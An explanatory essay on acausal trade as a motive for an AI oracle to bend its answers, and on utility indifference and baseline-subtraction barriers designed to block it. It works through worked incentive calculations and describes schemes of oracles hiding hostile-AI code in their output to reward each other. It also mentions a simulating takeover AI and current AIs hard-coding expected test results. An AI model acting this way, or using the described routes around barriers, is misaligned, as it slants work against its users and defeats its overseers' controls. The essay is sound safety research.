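# Designing an AI's objective to block acausal trade

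## How an oracle could be paid by agents it never meets

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, present this as a way to restrain a potentially dangerous AI, with people deciding what to do with its answers. But those answers can change what people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate people through their answers, since this would extend their influence over the world, and that a very intelligent oracle might succeed.

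Acausal trade could give an oracle a motive to slant its answers. The term covers cooperation between agents that cannot affect each other, where each serves the other's aims because it predicts that the other will do the same. An oracle might therefore expect an agent it will never meet to reward it for a slanted answer. Several proposals try to remove this motive by changing the oracle's values so that the reward is worthless to it.

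To specify what an AI values, researchers usually write down a utility function, a rule that gives a number to every way the world might turn out. The AI picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. For an oracle, the number can be a reward, say between 0 and 1, which a person or a program assigns after checking the answer. The designers want the oracle to care about a single episode, which consists of one question, one answer and the reward for that answer.

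Researchers who study AI training use "episode" more broadly. *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which can span many conversations. According to the essay, an AI that treated its whole deployment as one episode would have a much more plausible route to high reward through seizing control. So the narrow definition is already a safety measure of sorts. Whether a trained AI would value its reward at all is an open question, but assuming so is less artificial than it once looked. Alex Mallen of Redwood reports in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) that current AIs routinely take unintended actions to score well, for example by writing the expected test results into a program that should have computed them.

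### Cooperation without contact

The idea of acausal trade grew out of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which a player faces her psychological twin. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both players know that they reason in the same way, but neither player's choice causes the other's.

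Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best effects. Her act doesn't affect her twin's choice, so she treats that choice as fixed and sees that defecting brings her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. She defects, the twin does the same, and each leaves with $1,000. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anything runs or predicts that procedure. Because the twins share a procedure, she considers only two outcomes, one where both cooperate and get $1 million each and one where both defect and get $1,000 each, so she cooperates.

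In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), a functional agent computes E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)], the expected utility U when she sets her decision rule D̃, whereas a causal agent sets only the single act. The twin's choice is downstream of the rule but not of the act. The paper notes that a functional agent would need something like a formal theory of logical causality to draw the causal graph. The dependence is obvious between exact twins, but it is a matter of judgement between an oracle and a stranger that has modelled it roughly.

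*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that an agent following functional decision theory stops cooperating when her opponent follows causal decision theory, because the opponent's choice no longer depends on the procedure she is running. This dependence does not require a copy of the agent, though. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a good predictor contains a kind of twin, an accurate representation of the agent's procedure, so its prediction matches her choice except when the predictor makes an error.

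That step allows strangers to trade. Two AIs may want different things, such as paperclips and staples, and each may make some of what the other wants because each predicts the other's policy. Neither has to be certain that the other exists, as long as it thinks the chance is high enough to make the trade worthwhile. An AI gains nothing by deciding to cheat at the last minute if its partner has already predicted that decision. Caspar Oesterheld extends the idea in a paper on cooperation across a multiverse. He argues that someone who cares about what happens in distant civilisations should take their inhabitants' values into account, because doing so makes it more likely that sufficiently similar reasoners there do the same in return.

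### An oracle that designs its successor

An invented example, with invented numbers, shows how a trade of this kind could affect an oracle. A company asks its oracle to design a more powerful successor AI system. The oracle can submit one of two designs. The honest design serves the user and earns a reward of 0.8. The bent design is slanted towards the successor's own aims, works slightly less well, and earns 0.7. With nobody else involved, an oracle that maximises reward submits the honest design. Suppose, though, that another agent wants the bent design and would raise the oracle's reward to 1 in exchange.

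**An observing partner.** The payer could be the successor itself. Once the company has built it and switched it on, the successor can read the records, find that the oracle bent the design in its favour, and set the oracle's reward to 1. Any later agent that can see what the oracle did and then pay for it is an observing partner. Let q be the probability that payment follows a bent design, and suppose that an honest design never brings one. The expected reward for bending is

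0.7 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 0.7 + 0.3q,

and this exceeds the honest 0.8 as soon as q is greater than one third. The threshold depends on what the slant costs. If the oracle hides it so well that the bent design earns 0.79, a q of about 5 per cent is enough.

There are reasons to think the cost could be low and q could be high. The oracle writes the design, so it can include a disposition to repay. Stuart Armstrong's *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes a scheme like this. Two oracles each include in their message the design of a hostile AI that would give the other oracle maximal reward. They put it in the least significant part of the output, where it barely reduces their own reward. Limiting oracles to very short answers does not rule out the scheme, because several of them could each supply a piece of the same hostile AI. Armstrong writes that whether oracles would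 do this depends on their decision theories, their incentives and the security precautions people take.

If the company enters the reward before anyone builds the successor, and the oracle cares only about that entry, the successor cannot reward the oracle. The successor could do so if the company scores the design after a trial run, or if the successor can rewrite the record later and the oracle cares about the record's final value. Mallen thinks whoever ends up in power would probably use some resources to reward past actions that helped, because so few would be needed. He considers the wider threat, that parties who never communicate with an AI could sway it, plausible but quite uncertain.

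Writers disagree about whether this counts as acausal trade. The successor's payment is an ordinary effect of the oracle's answer, but the two have no contact before the oracle has to choose. Armstrong calls the hostile-AI scheme "not true acausal trade", since the AI would most likely see what the oracles did. *"Fully" acausal trade* (Armstrong 2019) distinguishes playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy in the next room, whom one meets afterwards, from playing it against a copy in the next universe, and reserves "fully acausal" for the second case. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the phenomenon is the same in both cases and only the circumstances differ, so he would rather call the next-room version "pre-causal acausal trade". He called this a minor quibble, but the distinction matters to a designer because Armstrong reports that his simple method of breaking acausal trade works for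 the next universe and fails for the next room.

A distant partner never observes the oracle. It might be an AI in a region that no signal from the oracle can reach, with aims close to those the bent successor would pursue here. It pays if it predicts a bent design, and it never finds out whether it was right. It cannot change the reward on the company's screen, so it can pay only in something that the oracle's utility function counts elsewhere, such as reward for an oracle of the same type in the partner's region. For comparison, suppose this payment also brings the oracle's total to 1.

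Whether the oracle bends its design depends on its decision theory. A causal oracle treats the payment as having a fixed probability r, whatever it submits. The honest design is then worth 0.8 + 0.2r and the bent one 0.7 + 0.3r, which is never larger. A functional oracle treats the prediction as dependent on its choice. If the partner predicts correctly with probability p, it pays for a bent design with probability p and mistakenly pays for an honest one with probability 1 − p. Bending is then worth 0.7 + 0.3p and honesty 1 − 0.2p, so bending wins when p exceeds 0.6. Doubt about whether the partner exists makes bending much less attractive. Even with a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time, bending wins only if the oracle thinks it more than 40 per cent likely that the partner exists and is willing to pay.

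**A simulating partner.** An agent with enough computing power could run copies of the oracle's episode, including its question, and give a reward of 1 to copies that submit the bent design. Suppose the oracle can't tell whether it is the original or a copy, assigns probability s to being a copy, and values a copy's reward as much as the original's. Its expected reward from bending is then 0.7 + 0.3s. Bending has the higher expected reward when s is above one third, the same threshold as before. The threshold drops to one eleventh if the simulator also gives 0 to copies that submit the honest design. The simulator benefits because the original oracle reasons the same way and also submits the bent design.

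Inside a simulation, the oracle's answer does cause its reward, and the reward arrives within the episode. So neither causal reasoning nor the restriction to one episode protects the oracle here. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* mentions a similar speculation by Joe Carlsmith, in which an AI with only short-term concerns comes to believe that a future AI, having taken over, is simulating it to make it work towards that takeover. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* raises the general problem that an AI concerned only with a limited period can still acquire longer-term incentives if it is unsure which of several possible observers it is.

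### Why change the objective

Changing how the oracle decides seems more direct. *LCDT* proposes a modified causal decision theory meant to keep an AI from deceiving people while leaving it capable. But a causal oracle refuses to trade only with the distant partner. It still trades with an observing partner whenever q is high enough, and with a simulating partner whenever s is high enough. Other oracles that its designers do not control can also influence it. If a functional oracle elsewhere commits to sending a harmful message, a causal oracle that can read that oracle's code treats the commitment as fixed, and may find that its own best reply is also a harmful message.

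A comment under Armstrong's post on oracles imagines two oracles, one predicting share prices and the other crop yields. Each forecasts what would happen if it were switched off. In each forecast, the other oracle is still running and its numbers contain the code of a hostile AI. That AI then manipulates prices and harvests so that they spell out the same code. Both forecasts are correct, and both release the AI. As the commenter says, causal reasoning does not prevent this. A barrier against payment would probably not prevent it either, since neither oracle is seeking a reward.

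Physical isolation offers less protection. Thick walls and cut cables block signals, but a distant partner sends none, and the successor reaches the world through the oracle's answer, the one channel that has to stay open. All three partners need an oracle that values what they offer, so a change to its objective could stop all of them at once.

Some people who have thought hard about acausal trade doubt that it needs to be stopped, and one of their arguments is that such deals are too improbable. The oracle would have to guess, from its own calculations alone, which partners exist, what they want and what division of the gains they would accept. If few partners take part, each gains less and so contributes less, which shrinks the trade further. The usual reply is that there may be enough possible partners to make up for the guesswork. The improbability argument applies best to distant partners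 and has little force against the successor, whose existence follows from the oracle's own answer.

The other argument is that acausal dealings would be benign. Agents reasoning about what everyone could accept might converge on familiar norms, such as not entering another's territory without consent. Even a defender of this view doubts that AI systems would discover and obey such norms automatically. Critics add that many of these agents may themselves be AIs that escaped their makers' control.

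If a barrier seems worth building, its designers have to know which of the three payments it blocks, because an AI whose objective ignores distant regions may still respond to a successor that can edit the reward record. They also have to know whether the barrier will last. An AI that reflects on its own objective may remove the barrier if it finds that the barrier puts it at a disadvantage, and an oracle that designs AI systems may leave the barrier out of the next one. The oracle must also remain useful to the company, which wants a good design for a successor. An oracle that doesn't care at all what happens once the successor exists may have little reason to provide one.

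## Utility indifference: cancelling the value of a chosen event

Designers could make a payment worthless to the oracle through utility indifference, which means adjusting an AI's utility function so that the AI gains nothing from changing the probability of an event they have chosen. The method began with a different problem, described by Armstrong (2010) in *Utility indifference*, in which a person has a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. A capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But an AI that did not care whether the explosives went off would probably leave them alone, because seizing them would only complicate its plans.

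To get such an AI by giving destruction the same utility as a successful betrayal, the designers would have to know how much utility the AI attaches to betrayal. If they knew that, they could simply set it to zero. Armstrong's correction is for a utility function too complicated for its designers to follow.

### Making two outcomes equally good

Let u be the AI's utility function, and let X be a random event that is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. In the detonator example, X = 1 sets off the explosives. Armstrong first groups the possible worlds by their history up to X. Each group E then splits into E1, the worlds where X = 1, and E0, the worlds where X = 0.

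Write U(E1) for the average utility of the worlds in E1, weighted by their probabilities, and U(E0) for the same average over E0. The corrected utility function v equals u everywhere except in E1, where

v = u − U(E1) + U(E0).

The correction replaces what the AI would expect to get after X = 1 with what it would expect after X = 0. The two added terms are the same for every world in E1, so the average of v over E1 is U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0) = U(E0), which is also its average over E0. Before X, the AI therefore expects p × U(E0) + (1 − p) × U(E0) = U(E0) from the group, whatever p is, so it gains nothing by making X = 1 more or less likely.

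New information keeps the balance, because worlds in the same group look identical until X, so anything the AI learns before then either rules out the whole group or leaves both halves in place. The AI also keeps its aims after X = 1, because adding the same number to the utility of every world in E1 does not change how the AI ranks them.

Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement for X because the probability of a quantum outcome stays fixed. If the AI were uncertain about X only because it lacked information, p would change as it learned more. U(E0) is a total divided by the probability of E0, so an AI that worked out in advance that X = 0 was impossible would have to compute zero divided by zero. Armstrong would also accept a coin toss in a chaotic environment. For the explosives, the measurement can be nearly certain to come out as 1, so that the detonator almost always works while the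 AI plans as if it never will.

A commenter on Armstrong's *AI indifference through utility manipulation* (2010) suggested, as a shortcut, setting the AI's prior probability for every X = 1 world to zero. Armstrong agreed that this would have the same effect, but the AI would then believe something false. It would eventually witness an event it had thought impossible, and since it would still prefer X = 0, it might act to change its own prior. Correcting the utility function leaves the AI's beliefs accurate.

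### Events the AI can rig

An AI can influence most of the events that designers care about, unlike a quantum measurement. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an AI that gives equal probability to cake and death being the correct value. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask its programmers which is right. It already knows that they will answer "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1, but if it doesn't, it can cause three deaths, each worth 0.5 in expectation, for a total of 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Armstrong's remedy is to require that no action by the AI can change the probability it expects to assign to any value being correct.

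*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) later extends this requirement to events in general. It defines an event as unriggable if, at every point in the AI's history, the event's probability is the same whatever policy the AI follows, and riggable otherwise.

They illustrate the difference with a robot that works at a concert venue. Half of the people who arrive are old enough to drink, and a person's looks correctly indicate whether they are old enough two times out of three. The robot can give an arrival a wristband marking them as an adult, refuse them one, or check their ID, which loses the robot 1 point. One time in a hundred, a human checks the ID afterwards, corrects any mistake and takes 1 point from the robot for it. Later the robot serves at the bar, where it gains 1 point for giving a drink to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for giving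 a drink to someone without.

Each of these rewards works well alone. With only the door reward, the robot gives wristbands to people who look like adults, and with only the bar reward, it serves people who have wristbands. But if the designers add the two rewards together, the robot gives everyone a wristband. If it judges by looks, it pays a fine with probability 1/300 and sells a drink to half of the arrivals, for an expected reward of 149/300, about 0.5. If it gives everyone a wristband, it pays a fine with probability 1/200 and sells a drink the rest of the time, for an expected reward of 99/100.

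One repair, the policy counterfactual, replaces an event the robot can rig with a question about a fixed default policy. The bar reward now depends on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everybody's ID, instead of on whether they have one. That depends only on the customer's age, which the robot can't change, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks to the people it believes are adults. The default doesn't have to be a good policy. Here, actually checking everybody's ID would give the robot an average reward of −1.

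A drawback of this method is that the real wristband no longer controls what the robot serves. Armstrong and O'Rourke keep that control by using the causal counterfactual, which rewards the robot only through events it cannot influence that are correlated with the one it could rig. The bar reward counts only customers whose ID a human has checked. The robot earns 1 for serving a checked adult and loses 1 for serving a checked minor. It gains nothing from false wristbands, because the human has already corrected them in every case that counts. At the bar it still follows the wristband, since a person wearing one can't be a checked minor.

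Effective disbelief makes an AI behave as if a chosen event could never happen, without giving it a false belief. Take an unriggable event Z, and give the AI a constant reward c whenever Z happens and its ordinary reward R when it doesn't. Its expected reward is

c × P(Z) + P(not Z) × (expected R, given not Z).

P(Z) is the same for every policy, so the AI can improve only the last factor, which is also what an AI convinced that Z was impossible would maximise. The AI would therefore bet against Z at any odds, because losing the bet would not change its reward. If Z is "no human checks this ID", the robot behaves as if a human checked everyone, although 99 people out of 100 go unchecked.

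### Cancelling a payment to the oracle

Let X = 1 mean that a partner pays the oracle that is designing a successor. The bent design is worth 0.7 without payment and 1 with payment, so if the oracle submits it, U(E1) is 1 and U(E0) is 0.7. The corrected utility of a paid world is then 1 − 1 + 0.7 = 0.7. The bent design is therefore worth 0.7 for any probability q of payment, and the oracle submits the honest design, which is still worth 0.8. Without the correction, it would submit the bent design for any q above one third.

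The correction also works when a distant partner rewards the oracle based on a prediction of what the oracle will do. Even a functional oracle now gets 0.7 for bending and 0.8 for honesty, however accurate the prediction is. The oracle can still believe that the partner exists, because that belief no longer affects its choice.

Effective disbelief would not work here, because the oracle can rig payment by bending the design. If the designers fixed the value of every paid world at 0.9, for example, bending would be worth 0.7 + 0.2q, and would be the better choice once q passed one half. If they fixed it at 0, the oracle would have a reason to prevent payments, and doing so might make its work worse. The 2010 correction avoids both problems by valuing a paid world at what the same history would have been worth without the payment.

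The AI's behavior depends heavily on how finely the correction sorts those histories. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies a version for an AI with an off switch. This version averages over all the worlds that follow a given action, without grouping them by their history up to the event. Suppose the AI gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. The AI can also build an arm that presses the switch whenever the coin lands tails. The switch then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the unpressed worlds average 10, and the correction gives the pressed worlds 10 as well. The AI therefore builds the arm, because doing so is worth 10 instead of 5.

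A partner could exploit the same flaw. Suppose the bent design's 0.7 is an average because it passes the company's trial 70 per cent of the time, for a reward of 1, and otherwise fails, for a reward of 0. The partner promises to pay if the design fails and not otherwise. The design then passes in every unpaid world, so the coarse correction also assigns a value of 1 to the paid worlds, where it fails. The bent design therefore scores 1, against 0.8 for the honest one.

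Armstrong's finer grouping blocks this scheme if the trial comes before the payment. When a commenter proposed buying a lottery ticket and arranging to die if it lost, Armstrong replied that both halves of a group share the same history, so the ticket has already lost in both. Likewise, a design that has failed its trial is worth 0 whether or not payment follows.

However, the correction still needs some worlds in which the design fails and the partner doesn't pay. If the partner always pays, no such worlds exist, and the calculation again becomes zero divided by zero. The more reliable the partner, the closer the oracle comes to this problem. In the explosives example, the designers supply the random event themselves, so they can leave a small chance that X = 0. They could do something similar on their own computers, for instance by making every later edit to the reward record fail at random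 one time in a million. They can't do this to a distant partner, which decides for itself when to pay.

### What the designers have to name

Any payment that the designers leave out of X keeps its full value. Armstrong explains that rewards promised for X = 1 disappear from the AI's utility, while rewards promised for X = 0 count in both cases. Suppose the designers define payment as someone raising the reward record after the company has filled it in. The successor could instead behave unusually well during its trial, so that the company itself enters 0.85 for the bent design. Because this isn't payment under the definition, it raises the value of the unpaid worlds, and through them the value of the paid ones, so the bent design scores higher than the honest design's 0.8.

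The barrier also fails to stop threats if X covers only payments. A simulator can also give 0 to copies that submit the honest design. Even if the correction brings the paid copies down to 0.7, honesty is worth only 0.8 × (1 − s), where s is the probability that the oracle is a copy. The oracle gives in once s is above one eighth. Without any barrier the threshold was one eleventh, so the barrier helps little.

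A very broad definition, such as any reward that an agent gives the oracle because it likes the answer, would also cover the company's own reward, and an oracle indifferent to that reward has no reason to design anything well. More generally, Holtman (2021) points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that designers can always produce indifference, in the extreme case by deleting everything the AI values, so the hard part is keeping the AI useful.

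Holtman also shows that an AI indifferent to an event may still care about the objects involved in it. He designs an AI that makes paperclips and does not care what instructions will later arrive at its input terminal. But the AI might still take the terminal apart and make paperclips from its metal. He fixes this by putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying scrap metal that is easier to get. Similarly, an oracle indifferent to one database entry might still value a backup of that entry or the computer that stores it. The baseline barrier grew out of the same idea as utility indifference, but it compares the world with one in which the AI never ran, so it doesn't need a list of what trading partners might offer.

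### Who sorts the worlds

Someone also has to put the worlds into groups and calculate the averages. Armstrong thinks people are unlikely to manage this and that the AI would be much better at it, but he calls giving the AI the task potentially dangerous. He proves that an AI can treat several groups as one until it learns to tell them apart. The proof relies on X having the same probability in every group, which is true for a quantum measurement but not for a payment that depends on the design.

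The averages also have to match what the AI expects. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the AI knows the true model of its world, and they warn that if its estimate differs, the designers must use that estimate instead. Suppose the designers think that a paid world is worth 0.8 and the oracle expects 1. The correction then values a paid world at 1 − 0.8 + 0.7 = 0.9, and bending wins once q is above one half. If the oracle hides the slant so well that the bent design earns 0.79 unpaid, an error of only 0.02 is enough to make bending win at the same threshold.

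Simulated copies are even harder to classify, because a copy runs inside a simulator's computer and so has a different history from the original. The 2010 construction has no rule for pairing a rewarded copy with the unrewarded original.

In 2010, a commenter argued to Armstrong that a real AI's utility calculation would be a product of all its inputs and internal calculations rather than a separate piece of code, which leaves nothing obvious to correct. Armstrong replied that the correction is much simpler than the utility function and needs only a limited understanding of it. That may be true, but someone must still be able to find the utility function, and the objection looks stronger now that developers train AI systems instead of writing their goals by hand. An oracle's reward is easier to find than most goals because the company enters it as a number, but training might produce an oracle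 that values something else.

### Whether indifference is enough

Even if the correction works perfectly, the oracle does nothing to stop a payment. Soares and colleagues prove that their indifferent AI will not give up anything, however small, to protect something that matters only if the chosen event happens. An oracle that noticed a partner's offer would likewise have no reason to report it to the company. A reader commenting on Arbital's encyclopedia-style article *Utility indifference* objects that the method treats symptoms rather than the underlying problem, the AI's lack of humility about its own goals. Armstrong and O'Rourke themselves hope research will go beyond indifference, towards AIs that actively help people correct them.

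If the goal is only to block trade, though, the oracle may not need to resist. A partner pays in order to get the bent design. If it predicts that payment will not change the oracle's choice, it has no reason to pay, and if it can't predict this, it only wastes its resources. The company is at greater risk when the oracle can hide the slant completely, because both designs then earn 0.8 and an oracle that is indifferent to payment has no reason to prefer the honest one.

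## Subtracting what would have happened without the AI

With utility indifference, designers have to define in advance which benefits from a trading partner the AI should be indifferent to, and the AI still values any they leave out. Armstrong's *Acausal trade barriers* (2015) proposes a correction that needs no such definition. It subtracts a baseline from the AI's utility, namely the utility expected if the AI had never started. A partner in another galaxy can't see whether the AI is running, so it would act the same way in both cases. The value of its actions therefore appears in both the total and the baseline, and cancels.

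Armstrong says in the post that acausal trade still confuses him, so he tests the idea on a simpler problem he understands better, in which two AIs know that they reason identically.

### Clippy and Stapley

Clippy's utility p is the number of paperclips in existence, and Stapley's utility s is the number of staples. The two have no causal contact. Each can cooperate by making ten of the item the other values, or defect by making one of the item it values itself. They are identical apart from their locations and utility functions, and both know this, so each expects the other to choose as it does. Mutual cooperation gives each of them ten of the items it values and mutual defection gives only one, so both cooperate.

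Now let X be the event that switches Clippy on. X is almost certain, but there is a tiny chance that it fails and Clippy never runs. Armstrong replaces p with

p′ = p − E(p|¬X),

where E(p|¬X) is the number of paperclips to expect if X fails. Stapley gets the same correction, with its own switching event Y. Since E(p) is P(X) × E(p|X) + P(¬X) × E(p|¬X), and the two probabilities add up to 1, the expected value of the new utility is

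E(p′) = P(X) × (E(p|X) − E(p|¬X)).

Clippy now values only the difference that its own start makes to the number of paperclips. The four possible outcomes, supposing that Stapley is running, are:

| Clippy | Stapley | Paperclips if Clippy runs | Paperclips if Clippy never runs | Expected p′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| cooperates | defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| defects | cooperates | 11 | 10 | P(X), about 1 |
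| defects | defects | 1 | 0 | P(X), about 1 |

Armstrong works out only the first and last rows, because two AIs that always make the same choice can't reach the middle two rows. The middle rows still help show that Clippy does better by defecting whatever Stapley does. Stapley's small chance of not starting doesn't affect the comparison, because it reduces the paperclips Stapley makes by the same proportion in both columns.

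The commenter mako yass asked whether the formula should subtract P(¬X) × E(p|¬X) instead of E(p|¬X). That would leave P(X) × E(p|X), which is about 10 for mutual cooperation and about 1 for mutual defection, so the trade would still happen. The barrier works only if the formula subtracts all of E(p|¬X), even though ¬X almost never occurs.

### Why the subtraction changes the choice

Subtracting a fixed number from a utility function normally doesn't change what an agent does. Armstrong remarks that the baseline "feels like a constant, but isn't exactly". In the table, the baseline is 10 when both AIs cooperate and 0 when both defect. If Clippy never starts, Stapley doesn't find out and still goes through the reasoning they share. So when Clippy considers cooperating, it has to assume that Stapley would make ten paperclips even if Clippy had never started.

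The baseline therefore has to be recalculated for every policy the AI considers. If the designers calculated it once, assuming cooperation, and fixed it at 10, mutual cooperation would be worth 0 and mutual defection −9, so Clippy would go back to cooperating.

The correction wouldn't change the behavior of an AI that follows causal decision theory. Such an AI treats Stapley's choice as fixed, so the baseline is a constant for it, and it defects with or without the barrier.

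### Is the result true by construction?

A commenter called Petter objected that the original utility functions gave the agents 10 for cooperating and the new ones give 0, so of course they stop cooperating, and whoever writes the utility functions can make the agents do anything. Armstrong replied that he hadn't removed the 10 by hand. His correction removes whatever the agents gain from acausal trade and keeps what they gain from their own actions. Petter answered that the result was then a tautology, and Armstrong replied that all of mathematics is tautologically true.

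Armstrong's argument in this exchange is stronger, because the formula doesn't depend on Stapley, staples or the number ten. Suppose the AI's own work produces D and a distant partner contributes T. The total is D + T with the AI running and T without it. The difference is D whatever T is, so designers don't have to guess who the partners are or what they might offer.

A commenter called JoshuaZ objected that the example is too symmetrical, because paperclips and staples need different resources and one of the AIs would probably end up with more to spare for improving itself. The same calculation still works in that case, because T cancels whether or not D and T are equal. Armstrong said he had assumed symmetry only to get a trade he could model, and had then broken the trade while keeping the symmetry, which suggested to him that the method works in general.

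Subtracting the baseline removes the partner's influence only if the partner's contribution and the AI's own add together. Clippy's utility rises by one for every paperclip, so a gift of ten doesn't affect the value of the one it makes itself. Suppose instead that an oracle's utility is its own reward multiplied by the reward of a sister oracle far away, which normally gets 0.5. A distant partner raises the sister's reward to 1 if it predicts that the first oracle will submit a bent design. If the first oracle never runs, its own reward is 0, so the baseline is 0 whatever the partner does. The first oracle's own expected reward is 0.7 for a bent design and 0.8 for an honest one, so bending is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and honesty only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the oracle added the two rewards, subtracting the baseline would cancel the sister's reward, and honesty would win by 0.8 to 0.7.

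It is also uncertain how well the puzzle represents trade between AIs that model each other only roughly. Armstrong claims only that the barrier would work if the puzzle is a good analogue.

### What counts as switching the AI on

One reader summed up the proposal as changing an AI's goal from how much of something exists to how much the AI's existence adds. Armstrong agreed, and said his version avoids the subtleties of defining "I". A commenter called Transfuturist doubted this, arguing that X is the event that activates Clippy, so proving that the barrier works would require a definition of Clippy. X could instead be a physical event, such as someone pressing a button labelled "release AI", but a button can fail. Armstrong said that he meant something close to this, but would use the failure itself, an extremely unlikely case in which someone presses the button and the AI doesn't start.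 This case is too unlikely to affect the AI's plans, but the AI can still calculate what would follow from it.

An event like that is much easier to describe than an identity, but copies can bring the problem of identity back. Suppose the company keeps a backup computer that starts the same oracle if the main one fails, and defines X as the main computer starting. If X doesn't happen, the backup submits the same design and gets the same reward. The baseline then equals the reward, 0.8 for an honest design and 0.7 for a bent one, so both score 0 after the subtraction and the oracle has no reason to prefer either. To avoid this, the company has to choose a failure that stops every copy that would do the same job, which means deciding what counts as a copy.

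Transfuturist also worried that an AI rewarded for its own impact would replace every other producer with its own subagents to take credit for their output. Armstrong believed that his setup avoids this, and the arithmetic supports his view. Suppose a factory run by people would make five paperclips without Clippy. If Clippy takes over the factory and its subagents make the same five, subtracting the baseline of five leaves no gain. Clippy gains only if its subagents make more than the people would have. That may still give it a reason to seize factories, but any AI that wants more paperclips would have the same reason.

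Transfuturist also worried that an AI that gives no value to worlds without itself would stop caring about what happens after its death. The example was a fictional boy who would accept a higher risk of dying to save his parents from torture. Armstrong's baseline is a world where the AI never started, so an AI that runs for a while and then shuts down still counts all the consequences of having run. This makes the barrier less distorting, but it also means that switching off an oracle after it answers doesn't cancel a later reward, if the oracle's original utility covers it.

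### An AI that values only what it causes

The commenter danieldewey asked whether the barrier just makes an AI that would accept acausal trades behave like a causal one, and when valuing "what happens given that I exist" would differ from valuing "what I directly cause". Armstrong answered that the two differ in acausal trade with agents who can check whether the AI exists.

Suppose Stapley makes ten paperclips, then finds out whether Clippy ever ran, and delivers them only if it did. Stapley still can't see what Clippy made. A causal Clippy defects, because it is already running and nothing it makes will affect the delivery. A functional Clippy with the barrier compares ten paperclips if it runs with none if it doesn't, so mutual cooperation is worth about 10 again, and it cooperates.

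If Stapley can also inspect Clippy's work, and delivers only in return for staples, then even the causal Clippy cooperates, because making staples causes the delivery. If Stapley can't see anything, both versions of Clippy defect. The barrier therefore has the same effect as causal reasoning only against partners who can't find out whether the AI ran.

Armstrong still saw a reason to prefer the barrier. He thought causal decision theory was unstable because an AI might replace it with something else, and he didn't know what. The barrier could be attached to a decision theory that an AI would keep. He also thought the barrier might let designers allow some acausal trades and block others. For example, they could subtract the baseline from only some of the things the AI values, so that it could still trade for the rest.

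*Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) discusses AIs that never give up utility now for more later, which could make them less likely to deceive their trainers. It proposes a deliberately limited decision theory, under which an AI would, among other things, defect against its own copies and try to cheat on acausal deals by pretending to be the sort of agent that keeps them. The essay cites Armstrong's barrier as one possible way to make an AI cheat in this way.

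An AI with the barrier has no reason to pretend that it lacks one, however. Transfuturist asked whether a partner could tell if an AI had utility p or p′, and Armstrong said that it could only estimate the probability, as in all acausal trade. Suppose an unmodified Stapley thinks there is a probability c that Clippy has no barrier and will choose as Stapley does, and that Clippy will otherwise defect. Cooperating is worth 10c staples to Stapley in expectation and defecting is worth 1, so Stapley cooperates if c is above one tenth. If Clippy does have the barrier, it defects and Stapley's effort is wasted. Eleven paperclips then exist, but only one counts toward p′, so Clippy had no motive to encourage the mistake.

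Training might make the barrier unnecessary against distant partners. Researchers at Redwood Research argue that an AI which seeks reward only on the current episode would probably follow causal decision theory. If it cooperated with itself across episodes, it would sometimes give up reward on the current one, and training would remove that behaviour. They accept that an AI could fake causal reasoning during training, but think that one seeking only current-episode reward would have no reason to protect its real decision theory for later. The argument is weaker when the AI alters a design in a way that loses almost no reward, because training has little to penalise.

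### When the payer can check

For the company's oracle, let X be the oracle starting up. If it doesn't start, it submits no design and gets no reward, so the company's part of the baseline is 0. Suppose a distant partner correctly predicts a bent design and sends a payment worth 0.3. With the company's reward of 0.7, the total is 1. The partner doesn't know whether the oracle started and would send the payment either way, so the baseline is 0.3 and the bent design is worth 0.7 after the subtraction. The honest design is worth 0.8, so the oracle submits that one, even if the company doesn't know that the partner exists.

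The successor is different because it exists only if the oracle ran. If the oracle doesn't start, nobody builds the bent successor and there is no payment, so the baseline is 0 and the payment keeps its full value. Bending is then the better choice once the probability of payment is above one third, the same threshold as without a barrier.

The successor is like the copy in the next room, and Armstrong acknowledged in 2019 that his method fails against that copy. The copy will interact with the AI after both have decided, so it can make its side of the deal depend on whether the AI was ever there. Two oracles that each design a hostile AI to reward the other get past the barrier for the same reason, since the hostile AI exists only because of their answers.

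The barrier works only if the trading partner behaves the same way whether or not the AI started. A partner too far away for the AI to affect is certain to do so, but a nearby one will too if it can't tell whether the AI started. If the company destroyed every trace of the oracle's work, a later AI with an unrelated origin couldn't tell whether the oracle had run. Any reward it gave would also appear in the baseline and cancel out. This doesn't work for the successor, because its own existence proves that the oracle ran.

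The barrier weakens gradually as the payer becomes more likely to know whether the oracle ran. Suppose a payer is certain to reward a bent design, but if the oracle had never started, would notice with probability d and keep the money. A share d of the payment then remains after the subtraction, so the bent design is worth 0.7 + 0.3d. This exceeds the honest design's 0.8 when d is above one third. If the oracle hides the slant well, bending is worthwhile at a much lower d.

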